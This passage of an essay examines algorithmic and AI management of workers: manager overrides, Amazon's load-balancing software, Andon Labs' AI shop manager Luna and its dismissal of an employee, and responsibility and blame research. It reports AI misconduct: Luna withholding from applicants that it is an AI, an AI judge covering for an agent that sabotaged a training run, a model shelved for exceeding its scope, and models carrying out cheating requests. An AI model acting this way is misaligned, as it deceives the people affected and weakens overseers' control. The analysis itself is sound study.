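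The evidence from shops and packing stations is compatible, because the same person can make both good and bad overrides. Suppose a manager handles 100 schedules, and ten contain a mistake that only she can see, such as a delivery missing from the forecast. Each mistake would cost the firm £200. She corrects eight of them, which saves £1,600, but she also changes 30 schedules that were fine, which costs £30 each, or £900. Her overrides gain the firm £700. The firm then improves the data so that only two schedules contain such mistakes. She corrects both, which saves £400, but still makes the unnecessary changes that cost £900. Her overrides now lose the firm £500, though she is no worse at her job. Findings about overrides therefore go out of date as the software changes, and a firm should not rely on a result from 2022 to decide how much freedom its managers need today.

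People also override algorithms for reasons that accuracy measures don't capture. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, evaluated a pilot in an inspections department that tried two algorithms, one more sophisticated than the other. Both predicted considerably better than the inspectors. Decisions did not improve, however, because the inspectors used their authority to override the recommendations, partly because of the organisation's other aims. A count of overrides therefore can't show whether an inspector was being stubborn or doing a part of the job that the algorithm didn't cover.

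Giving people some influence over an algorithm may make them more willing to follow it. Kawaguchi, in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, ran a field experiment at a drinks vending machine business, where an algorithm advised workers on which products to stock. On average, workers were reluctant to follow the advice, but they became more willing when the algorithm used their forecasts. They may have thought the advice had improved, or just liked being consulted. The difference would matter for a roster, because a firm could ask workers for their preferences and then give those preferences almost no weight.

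### Amazon's managers and the load-balancing software

Amazon came to see its managers' right to override a work-allocation system as an obstacle, according to a July 2026 Business Insider report based on leaked documents and messages. The company has been testing the system, called Full Facility Load Balancing, in its warehouses. The system recommends moving workers between areas based on parcel volumes and forecasts, and it updates its calculations about every three minutes, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket* ("Now Amazon's employees are to be treated like parcels"). Amazon estimated that a large-scale rollout could save $193 million and nearly seven million hours of work a year.

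Some managers ignored the recommendations or worked around them. Newmoney's *Amazon* reports that one manager asked for the system to be turned off immediately, promising to explain later, and that a product manager replied within minutes that the team would disable enforcement for the time being. Managers complained that the software removed people after a brief drop in parcels, even though work might pick up again minutes later. One asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavy man was better at chasing parcels than a 67-year-old woman who weighed less than 45 kilos, according to El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* ("Turn it off now and I'll explain").

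Amazon's documents, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT Home, give a less flattering account of the managers, describing warehouses that kept more staff than they needed and altered time records to hide the hours. Both accounts could be true, because a manager can know that parcel volume will pick up again and also want spare people in her area in case she misses a target. The economics of delegation would predict both, though here the delegates are human managers and the company wants to use software to limit their discretion.

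The documents set enforcement of the software's decisions as the goal for 2026, partly on the grounds that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless people follow it. This argument has some merit, because when a manager rejects a recommendation to move four people, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had moved. But the company could learn that by enforcing the recommendations during randomly chosen hours and comparing the results with hours when managers were free to override. It would also learn which overrides were worth keeping, which it can't do if it abolishes them.

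Amazon disputes the report. A spokesperson said that its premise was incorrect, that only a few American sites were testing the technology, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. The company also said that some of the material came from an early planning document and did not reflect how the system works now. Leaked messages can show that some managers objected, but not how many, or whether their warehouses ran better as a result.

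The speed of the system may limit managers more than any rule on enforcement. Software that recalculates every three minutes does so 160 times in an eight-hour shift. A manager who took one minute to consider each set of recommendations would need two hours and 40 minutes. She will more likely accept most of them unread or turn the software off, and neither gives her the control that people usually mean when they ask for a right to override.

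### Why people accept one machine and resist another

These findings conflict partly because some people had more to lose than others. Resistance appeared mainly where the machine took something away. On Wikipedia, contributors could lose their edits, and at Amazon, managers could lose the people they relied on to meet their targets. The volunteers who built Lego lost nothing by following the robot, and the two groups of pickers at Alibaba got equally good lists. None of the acceptance experiments gave one group worse assignments and asked whether they still considered the machine fair, so they don't show how workers would judge a machine that assigned them a third Saturday.

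Findings also depend on whether people were judging an imaginary boss or a real one. People who imagine a decision don't have to work the shift, and they may picture a better or worse algorithm than any firm would use. This can't fully explain why findings differ, because Bai and colleagues' online participants judged algorithmic assignment to be fairer than a person's, as real pickers did, while Lee's participants rated the two about equal when the decision seemed mechanical. People's answers probably also depend on which human they compare the software with, and almost any software will seem fair to someone who pictures a foreman with favourites.

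"Transparency" means different things in this research. Alibaba's pickers saw that a machine had apparently assigned their work, but not what rule it followed. The employees in Tong and colleagues' experiment learned that AI had produced their feedback, and performed worse. Wikipedia's contributors could discuss how the program worked and press for changes. A firm that tells its staff "an algorithm made this roster" discloses only as much as Alibaba did. If it also publishes the algorithm's weights, workers can see that an uneven split of Saturdays counts for little, and acceptance may fall. But any remaining acceptance will be better evidence that they agree to the arrangement.

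The studies support a modest version of Barnard's view. People often readily accept routine assignments from a machine, and sometimes prefer them. A firm can reasonably expect workers to follow an allocation system's ordinary instructions. The studies do not establish that workers have a duty to follow them, because acceptance depended on how fast or impartial the machine seemed, and Lee's participants did not credit the algorithm with authority even when they approved of its decision.

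A language-model manager could change this in either direction. Older systems could not give a worker reasons or take account of her reply, and Lee's participants disliked algorithms partly because they seemed to lack human judgement. A system that asks a worker about her weekends and explains its choice may seem to have that judgement. It may also be good at persuading her to accept a bad shift, or at talking a human manager out of a justified override. Higher acceptance of such a system would therefore need even more careful interpretation than the Alibaba results.

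The studies suggest that overriding the software improves decisions when the person has relevant information that the software lacks, has time to think and wants the right outcome. It does harm when people depart from sound instructions out of habit, or because the instructions are hard to follow. But the researchers mostly judged overrides by their effect on output or on the quality of decisions. They did not measure whether a manager's right to override protects the workers being scheduled, and there are reasons to doubt that it reliably does. For example, a manager who overrides the software to keep her most dependable people on the busiest night may give a Saturday shift to someone who has already worked two.

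An override also corrects only one roster. Sun and colleagues got better results by changing the instructions than by leaving workers to deviate from them, and Wikipedia's contributors got the program's rules changed for everybody. If a manager takes the worker off her third Saturday but nobody changes the software's objective, it may well propose a third Saturday for one of her colleagues next month, who will then have to find a manager willing to listen.

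## What happened when AI systems were put in charge of staff

In 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents with real money, put language-model agents in charge of two small businesses and their staff. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and games, opened on 1 April under an agent called Luna. A café in Stockholm followed on 18 April under an agent called Mona, according to Business Today (2026). Unlike the software in most earlier experiments, both agents could discuss shifts with staff and respond to excuses.

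### What the agents could decide

The lab gave Luna $100,000, internet access and a company card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and telephone. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, on the grounds that knowing this would put good candidates off. That weakens any claim that workers agreed to an AI manager when they applied.

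Luna told Sherwood News that it needed approval from "the board", meaning people at the lab, to change the opening hours, spend large sums or alter policy, but otherwise had "a lot of autonomy day to day". In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening, Luna mentions setting prices, securing consignment deals and launching a book club. An agent's description of its own mandate is weak evidence, but the lab's supervision is consistent with it. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), software continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its standing instructions and alerts the lab to breaches, and staff can then intervene by messaging Luna.

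Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs everyone in the San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the lab's assurance that no one's livelihood there depends on an AI's judgement alone, which the lab qualified with "For now."

In Stockholm, Mona found suppliers, set prices, hired staff, kept the accounts and applied for food permits. Hanna Petersson, who works for the lab, says in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* that the aim is to see what ethical questions arise when an AI "employs other people". The lab employs the staff in San Francisco, but it is less clear who legally employs those in Stockholm, though Fortune reports that the café there passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

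### Rosters, leave and late arrivals

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff roster and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. The Next Web doesn't explain how Luna lost it, but a known weakness of such agents may be the cause. A language model works from a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent built on one has to look up anything that no longer fits, and it won't use a saved document unless something prompts it to look.

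TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, gives figures the lab published for both agents. Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

A manager who approves every request is hardly using her discretion, and a shared calendar could do the same. If the warehouse's scheduler worked this way, the worker facing a third Saturday night could get the night off by asking, but someone would have to replace her, perhaps a colleague who had also worked the last two. A shop with two or three employees may have no replacement, so a single approval can determine whether it opens.

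Luna also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law. TechFeed notes that the state can require extra pay for working seven days in a row, so the schedule may have been lawful with that pay. The optimiser at Suita has a rule against working more than six days in any seven. A firm could check an agent's roster against the same rule before publishing it, even if the agent doesn't understand the law.

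Some of Mona's mistakes were easier to spot. Willison (2026) quotes the lab's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. They had checked its suggestion against what they knew, much as the warehouse worker did when the system sent her to an empty dock. The staff later displayed Mona's odder purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

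Workers could do less when the agent was unavailable. In June, two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something at Andon Market, where customers order by talking to Luna by telephone. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not take cash or cards because nobody had authorised it. A human manager who goes out for lunch normally leaves someone in charge of the till, but the lab had concentrated the permissions in the agent.

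### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee and said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had done so. The new element was a language model acting as the manager, since platforms had been closing workers' accounts automatically for years.

The episode began when Luna wrote a handbook after being asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness to reduced hours or dismissal. The handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to a post by the lab quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The file still existed, and Luna found it when someone told it to search.

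One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. One Sunday the employee, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another day the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all", and the employee clocked in at 11:08.

Those replies matter because the handbook counted only unexcused lateness. Someone whose manager says a late start is no problem could reasonably conclude that the manager has excused it.

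Staff at the lab eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and recommended a documented verbal warning, milder than the written warning the handbook provided for. It said it chose this because there was "no prior formal step on file", and that it was ready to go further if the staff thought it had underweighted something.

The staff replied that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. TechFeed reports that these included a written warning. A member of staff also asked Luna to consider whether the shop was really the right place for this person. Lukas Petersson, the lab's chief executive, conceded that this was a leading question, according to the Russian magazine *Profile*, which retells a TIME article.

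Luna then went back through the record and listed other problems besides the lateness: ignored instructions and breaches of the spending rules (the employee had bought snacks on the company card). It recommended dismissal, but offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation, chose dismissal and carried it out.

The Next Web reports that Luna itself had issued warnings and arranged training for months. The logs that Mint quotes suggest otherwise, because Luna based its first recommendation on there having been no earlier formal step. People at the lab probably gave the warnings and didn't tell Luna. If so, the employee was managed both by people who were issuing warnings and by Luna, which was saying not to rush.

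In a later incident, the employee messaged that they were going out, and a camera showed the shop open and empty. Luna told them to come back at once. The incident did not contribute to the recommendation; Luna logged it as reinforcing a separation that the lab had "already greenlit".

Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. The lab also partly blames Luna's leniency for the shop's finances. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. But the rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If the shop pays its rent from that account, the rent would explain nearly all of the $38,814 drop, and leniency would explain very little.

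### The same case put to other models

Reports disagree about which of Anthropic's Claude models was running Luna. The lab's announcement, which NDTV reproduces, names Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lab is better placed to know. It has changed the model at least once, and by July Luna was running on Claude Fable 5. That month, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue". News Anyway places this after the dismissal. If so, Luna still failed to apply the handbook after switching models and recently rediscovering it.

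Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal with seven models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four recommended dismissal every time and that the more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and the lab did not explain why. After someone on X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not fire the employee, the lab tested it and found that it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

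Three runs are too few to establish how reliable a model is. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time has about an even chance of recommending it in all three runs, and one that recommends it only 20% of the time, as GPT-4o did, has about the same chance of never recommending it. GPT-5.6 Terra may therefore be no more reluctant to recommend dismissal than GPT-4o.

Even so, the comparison gives some reason to think that the staff's leading question did not determine the answer by itself, because at least one model resisted it. It also means that an employee's job could depend on which model the employer is using at the time. A firm that changes the model behind its scheduler has in effect changed managers, even though the mandate is the same. Jonny Holmström has proposed that firms review an agent's permissions after every model update, and that would apply here.

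The models agreed much more closely about hiring. After the dismissal, Luna considered an applicant whose record had several warning signs, including frequent job changes. In all 21 replays across the seven models, the model recommended hiring the applicant. When the lab reminded the models what had gone wrong with the previous employee, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs.

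Luna could not reach any of the referees but gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway, then again recommended hiring. The same recommendation came up in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant was turned down only after the lab made one successful reference check a condition of the job. The reminder had changed what the models said they would do, but it had not changed the outcome. This supports using triggers and limits that operate outside the agent. For example, a few lines of code that counted late arrivals would have alerted somebody by the ninth shift.

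### Who dismissed the employee

On the instrument view, the lab's announcement was mistaken and no AI fired anyone. The lab employed the worker, raised the question, supplied the facts that changed Luna's answer, and ended the employment. Petersson said that the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but that it saw no need to because the dismissal was warranted. The lab had therefore judged the merits itself. But if Luna's recommendation was the lab's act, so were Luna's replies to the employee, which means the lab said "no problem at all" to someone it was also warning.

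People who think Luna could hold authority would find better evidence in its everyday instructions than in its order to the employee to return to the empty shop. That order relied on reasons that already applied to anyone left in sole charge of an open shop, as Raz's dependence thesis requires. This makes it easy to justify but a poor test of authority, because the employee would have been wrong to leave even if Luna had said nothing. In Barnard's theory, the order had no authority if the employee read it and stayed out, though they may have gone before it arrived.

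When Luna approved a day off, the employee could presumably rely on the approval, and the lab could hardly have treated the absence as misconduct. Luna therefore had the power of a legal agent, in Chopra and White's sense, to change what the lab could demand of its staff, but this does not show that anyone had a duty to obey Luna.

The intermediate view best describes the ordinary weeks. Luna chose whom to interview, whom to schedule and which late arrivals to record, usually without people at the lab deciding first. It had less discretion over the dismissal than the headlines suggested. The lab held formal authority throughout, and its staff took back much of the real authority over that decision by asking Luna a leading question and filling in the history.

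People at the lab reviewed Luna's recommendation before acting on it, which seems to meet the new laws' requirements for human involvement in dismissals. But such laws are mostly written for cases where software makes a proposal and a person then checks it. At Andon Market, somebody at the lab hinted at the answer before Luna proposed it, so the lab was reviewing a recommendation that its own staff had prompted. An employer that wants to dismiss someone could do this deliberately, questioning an agent until it agrees and then presenting its agreement as an independent opinion. A reviewer could detect this only by reading the whole exchange, including the milder recommendation that came first.

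In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that the lab had given it "a real lease, real employees, real consequences". The lab signed the lease and employs the staff. If the shop fails, the lab will lose money and the workers will lose their jobs, but nothing comparable will happen to Luna.

In *Profile*'s retelling, Felix Carson, who works at the shop, told TIME that he found the arrangement repellent and stayed because he needed a job. He also described Luna as lenient and agreed that a human manager would probably have dismissed his colleague earlier, so his objection is not that Luna treats people harshly. He follows Luna's instructions while hoping that managers like it do not spread, which illustrates why compliance is poor evidence of legitimacy.

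### How well current systems keep to a mandate

This evidence comes from one company and a handful of workers. Pirate Wires reports that Luna had hired three people before the dismissal. An employee its reporter met in the shop confirmed the firing, but most of the detail comes from logs that Andon Labs selected. The dismissed employee did not respond to TIME's request for comment. Andon Labs also benefits from attention to its experiments. Its business is finding failures, so its openness about Luna's is less reassuring than it would be from a company selling AI managers.

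The agents' repeated leniency is more informative than the dismissal, which the lab described as a single event in which it had to remind Luna to act. Luna let lateness pass before and after the dismissal, and the two agents together refused none of 26 requests for leave. These were mostly failures to use authority they had been given, and the usual safeguards are poor at catching such failures. A cap on overtime or a narrow access token stops an agent from doing too much, but doesn't make it consult a handbook. Software that watches for breaches of an agent's instructions may not flag a friendly reply to a late employee.

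Agents can also go beyond what their principals allow. OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A firm therefore cannot assume that an agent will respect the written limits of its mandate. The seven-day week at Andon Market may be a small example, if the lab intended Luna to keep within labour law.

It is not clear that later models can do a job dependably. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee. The tests assessed the quality of the work rather than whether the models stayed within authorised limits, but a manager needs to do good work and stay within those limits.

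So far the AI manager has mostly been too lenient with the San Francisco staff. Petersson does not expect this to last. He told TIME that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless in pursuing goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. Four models recommended dismissal in every replay, which suggests that the leniency depended heavily on nobody asking whether to dismiss the employee. An agent that checked its handbook every morning might have issued the written warning by the ninth shift, which would have been fairer to the employee than months of reassurance. It might also have refused some of the 26 requests for leave, and the staff would then have needed someone at the lab who could overrule it.

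## Who answers for an allocation

Suppose the warehouse worker works her third Saturday night in a row and complains on Monday. She may want to know why it happened, to confront whoever was at fault, to recover what she paid the babysitter, and to have next Saturday off. People often call all of this accountability, but each part may have to come from a different party. For example, an employer can owe compensation for an accident it took every care to prevent, even though nobody would blame it. It helps to ask separately who must explain a bad allocation, who is to blame for it, who pays, and who must put it right.

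### What each party knew and controlled

The employer chose the software, approved its objective and decided how many people to hire, and staffing levels limit how fair any roster can be. It may know little about the vendor's model, but it holds the attendance records and receives the complaints. The line manager knows the staff, or can ask them. She can usually swap two names on a roster but not change the weights the software uses to produce the next one. The vendor knows how its software works, controls updates and default settings, and may have heard of the same fault from other customers, but it probably doesn't know about the individual worker affected.

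The system may hold more data about a worker's Saturdays than anyone else. A language-model agent could write her an explanation and, if its mandate allowed, swap her shift. But it has no money to pay her, and the employer still has to make sure the explanation is true and the swap goes through.

Blame depends on what people knew and could have done at the time, but the duties to explain and correct an allocation depend more on who can now open the records and change the roster. Those duties can therefore fall on someone who is blameless. They can also fall on someone who knows too little. Loi and Spielkamp point out that an employee may be entitled to an explanation from the personnel office but not from the office's boss or the software's developer, even when the boss and the developer made the choices that mattered.

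Compensation follows a different set of rules. Suppose a forklift driver, exhausted by a run of night shifts, injures a visiting lorry driver. The warehouse would normally be liable for its employee's carelessness, even if the warehouse itself had been careful. Gabison and Xian describe two further claims in American law that could apply to firms using AI agents: negligent selection, for adopting an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision, for failing to monitor it. The vendor might face a product liability claim, which usually doesn't depend on how careful the manufacturer was. One argument for making the vendor pay is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply, and users often can't detect or repair a defect. Vendors reply that they can't anticipate how customers will use their software, so Gabison and Xian expect the two sides to divide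 the risk by contract once the law is clear.

None of this helps a worker much if she has lost only a weekend, because accident law generally requires an injury or damage. Any money for her babysitting costs will have to come through her contract, a union agreement or her employer's goodwill.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in what they make, but they can't foresee or control everything that an autonomous algorithm does. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions. Robert Sparrow argued similarly about autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) presents his reasoning as a search among the developers, the user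 and the AI itself. Applied to a roster, the combined argument runs:

1. If anyone is responsible for the third Saturday, it is the developer, the user or the system.
2. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had some control over it.
3. Neither the developer nor the user could foresee or control this assignment, because the system worked it out.
4. The system cannot be responsible, since nobody can punish it in any sense that matters.
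5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting one of them. The third premise is weaker than it looks. Suppose a scheduler with no record of past weeks picked six of the 40 workers at random every Saturday. The chance that a particular worker would be on duty for three given Saturdays in a row is (6/40)³, or about 0.34%. Across 40 workers and a year of Saturdays, somebody would work at least a third in a row about seven times. Anyone who did this calculation could foresee that it would happen to someone, though not to whom.

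*The Start Button Problem* (2025) disputes the same premise, arguing that the commander in Sparrow's example had control because she chose to activate the weapon, so we can blame her when it kills the wrong person. This argument works if she knew, or should have known, that the risk was unreasonable, but less well if she took every sensible precaution and was unlucky.

Bad luck leaves nobody to blame whether a person or a machine makes the decision, so it does not create a responsibility gap specific to machines. The harder cases are choices that would have been somebody's fault if a person had made them. A human scheduler who noticed that the worker had worked the two previous Saturdays and gave her a third out of indifference would deserve blame. If a language-model agent makes the same choice, and the firm tested it carefully and saw no sign of trouble, it is hard to say who was indifferent.

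Others reject the first premise because the list leaves out the organisation. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that what an AI "does" is often something it does together with a team of people, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* extends this to developers, who also design and supervise their agents. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can handle any remaining uncertainty. A company can explain, pay and change its roster even if nobody foresaw a particular shift. Blaming the company is harder, because dozens of people may each have contributed a little, and a fine may fall on shareholders who played no part.

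The second premise is true of blame but false of other kinds of responsibility. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window will apologise and pay for the glass, even if she was watching him as closely as anyone could. Trystan Goetze defends a similar kind of responsibility for people whose work is closely connected to a machine's actions, and Daniel Tigard emphasises correcting what went wrong over finding a culprit. An operations director could say, "This is our system, and I'll fix it," without admitting fault. But if taking responsibility is voluntary, a firm can decline to take it, or leave it to a "roster owner" who has no power.

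Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that there are four responsibility gaps and that they need different remedies. In a culpability gap, there may be nobody to blame. In gaps of moral and public accountability, the people involved may be unable to explain their conduct to those it affects or to the public, respectively. In an active responsibility gap, they may be unaware of their duty to prevent harm or unable to fulfil it. In the warehouse, better records would help a manager explain a roster but would not give her time to check the next one. A fund could compensate workers for disrupted weekends, but it would not give them an explanation.

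John Danaher has described another gap, in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but nobody deserves punishment. That desire could lead to scapegoating. This gap doesn't mean a firm should find someone to punish, and a worker may still be entitled to a changed roster even when nobody was at fault.

### Sanctions on a system that has nothing to lose

A page said to come from a 1979 internal IBM training states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. Its origin is uncertain. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) reports that someone found the page among their father's work papers, that a flood later destroyed it, and that IBM's archives could not find a copy.

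Its argument needs a further premise, that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Organisations often separate the two, as when a company answers for a choice that a departed employee made. But this separation may be a problem when the decision-maker has nothing at stake. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. A human operator who misuses her authority may lose it, and she knows this when she decides. After an AI agent makes a bad decision, people investigate, adjust the software and perhaps call the vendor, but this response "happens around the system" and puts no pressure on the agent when it makes the choice.

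DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent assigned to fix a failed physics simulation. It could loosen a numerical tolerance so that the run finishes, which would hide the fault that the scientists needed to see. A scientist tempted to do this knows that it may damage her career, but that deterrent doesn't apply to an AI scheduler. The scheduler might similarly fill a Saturday night shift by recording a worker's training day as a day off.

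One objection is that nobody holds autopilots to account either, and that it is enough to hold their makers and operators responsible. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but observes that liability mostly takes effect after the damage, so the deployer must turn it into controls that work beforehand. He recommends that the process that proposes an action should never be the only one that approves and audits it. A second AI model may not be independent enough to check the first. In a simulation run by Anthropic, an AI judge declined to report an agent that had sabotaged a training run, because the judge shared the agent's objection to the run. For a roster, a short script that counts Saturday shifts may be a better check than a second copy of the scheduler.

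In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Andy Masley takes the opposite view to the maxim. He argues that social punishment is only a means to an end, and that we can monitor and correct computers far more invasively than people. If the goal is better rosters, he has a point. One correction to the scheduler can change everybody's shifts, while dismissing an unfair supervisor changes one team's. But someone has to notice the problem and want to fix it.

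Some writers would aim sanctions at the software itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold an AI agent, or an entity associated with it, accountable, especially where no owner can be found. In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) propose treating criminal AI agents as pure utility maximisers and designing disincentives to match. A disincentive can steer an optimiser, just as Suita's penalty for uneven Saturdays affects which roster the program selects, but nobody would say that the program had answered to the staff. An agent that cared about its own survival or reputation might respond to threats more as people do, but DeBardeleben warns that it might also resist being shut down or hide its defects.

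*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reviews research finding that people assign some responsibility to AI systems, though less than to humans. An employer could exploit this by blaming the AI scheduler.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame someone who had little to do with the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in complex automated systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, and the media coverage of them. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people misattribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, a network of ethnographers,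 explains.

In the warehouse, the manager who approves the roster gets the blame for a bad allocation. If she has an hour to review 400 assignments, she can spend only nine seconds on each. She is blamed because her name is on the approval, the worker knows her, and reprimanding her costs the firm less than rebuilding the scheduler. Blaming her also makes the problem look solved, so the firm may never repair the system.

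Laws that require human review can make this worse. The officer who corroborates a dismissal under California's act may see only the data that the software used, but her name will be on the file. If the dismissal is wrong, the employer can blame her. Laws that require review therefore need to give reviewers time, information and protection from reprisal, as the Platform Work Directive partly does.

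A manager who has time to check, sees a clear warning and ignores it has still done something wrong, and calling her a crumple zone would be an excuse. How much blame she deserves depends on how much control she had.

### Experiments on blame

If delegating a decision reduces the blame for it, people have a reason to delegate that is unrelated to efficiency. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich, in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, with five for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one each for the two receivers. In some versions, A could instead leave the choice to B. One receiver, chosen at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

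When A delegated and B chose the unfair division, receivers mainly punished B and hardly punished A. In the version with both delegation and punishment, which had 144 participants, A delegated three times as often as in the version without punishment. About 40% of the Bs who had to choose were unfair, so before any punishment A could expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6 points from delegating, compared with five from choosing fairly. When another group repeated the game for ten rounds, receivers did not learn to punish A more, and A delegated more and more often.

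In another version, A could delegate to a computerised die that was unfair 40% of the time. Doing so shifted some of the blame, but less than delegating to a person did. The result suggests that people partly excuse someone who leaves a decision to a process that cannot be at fault, although a die is a crude stand-in for a scheduler.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, compared human and machine delegates directly, with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's payment. For some the delegate was a fellow participant, and for others an algorithm that the experimenters had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person affected could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. These were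 the average adjustments after a failure:

| Whose answer was wrong | Delegate was a person | Delegate was a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker's own | +7.29 | +8.53 |
| Delegate's | +8.26 | +12.96 |

On average, people rewarded the decision-maker even after a failure. In those cases, decision-makers who had delegated to a machine received about 4.4 units more than those who had not delegated (p = 0.041), while delegating to a human made no statistically significant difference. After successes, neither kind of delegation made a significant difference.

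This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Feier and colleagues tested each column separately, but did not test whether the machine's advantage of 4.43 units was reliably larger than the human's 0.97. A rough calculation from their published averages and p-values suggests that a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Participants were also not significantly more likely to delegate to the machine (56%) than to a person (46%).

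The two experiments seem to disagree about human delegates, perhaps because the delegates did different things. In Zurich, B chose to take points from the receivers, while in the German study the delegate got a puzzle wrong. Blame may shift readily to someone who chose to be unfair but hardly at all to someone who made an honest mistake. An employer who blames the scheduler may therefore avoid more blame by describing it as a decision-maker than as faulty equipment.

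The evidence on people who work alongside machines is also mixed. Research that Feier and colleagues review found that observers put less blame on people who monitor AI than on people who work without it, the opposite of what one would expect from a moral crumple zone. But observers in a study have no scheduling contract to protect, so an employer might judge the manager more harshly than they would.

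Using a messenger to announce a decision can backfire. In *Shifting Blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how money had been divided. Where there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for an unfair division when the spokesperson announced it, because of the way spokespeople delivered the news. A chatbot that cheerfully tells workers they have a third Saturday shift could plausibly annoy them in the same way.

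### Setting a goal and looking away

An employer can tell a scheduler to cut costs without asking for anything improper. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) examined whether such vague instructions make people more willing to cheat. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do so.

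About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75% among people who had to write a rule for each number on the die, and to about half among those who chose a set of example reports to train the program. Of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. A second study, with 801 people who were free not to delegate, had similar results.

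The conditions are not perfectly comparable, because moving the dial a single notch from accuracy counted as partial cheating. But the pattern fits Köbis and colleagues' explanation that people find it easier to request dishonesty when they don't have to spell it out. A director who would never write "schedule her even if she has had no rest" might set a cost target that has the same result.

Further studies compared human delegates with language models that received written instructions. In the die-roll task, participants did not ask the models to cheat significantly more than they asked people to. But the human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in a task about evading tax. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting at the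 end of each instruction, which worked better than general reminders about honesty.

The four models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny. But the results suggest that a firm can lose a safeguard without noticing when software replaces a human scheduler. If her boss told her to falsify rest periods, she might refuse or tell the union. Without her, the firm needs another way to stop such an instruction. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may have the advantage of leaving more evidence. Unlike an oral hint to a supervisor, a cost target can stay on file with the date and the name of whoever set it.

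### Stanford's vaccine list

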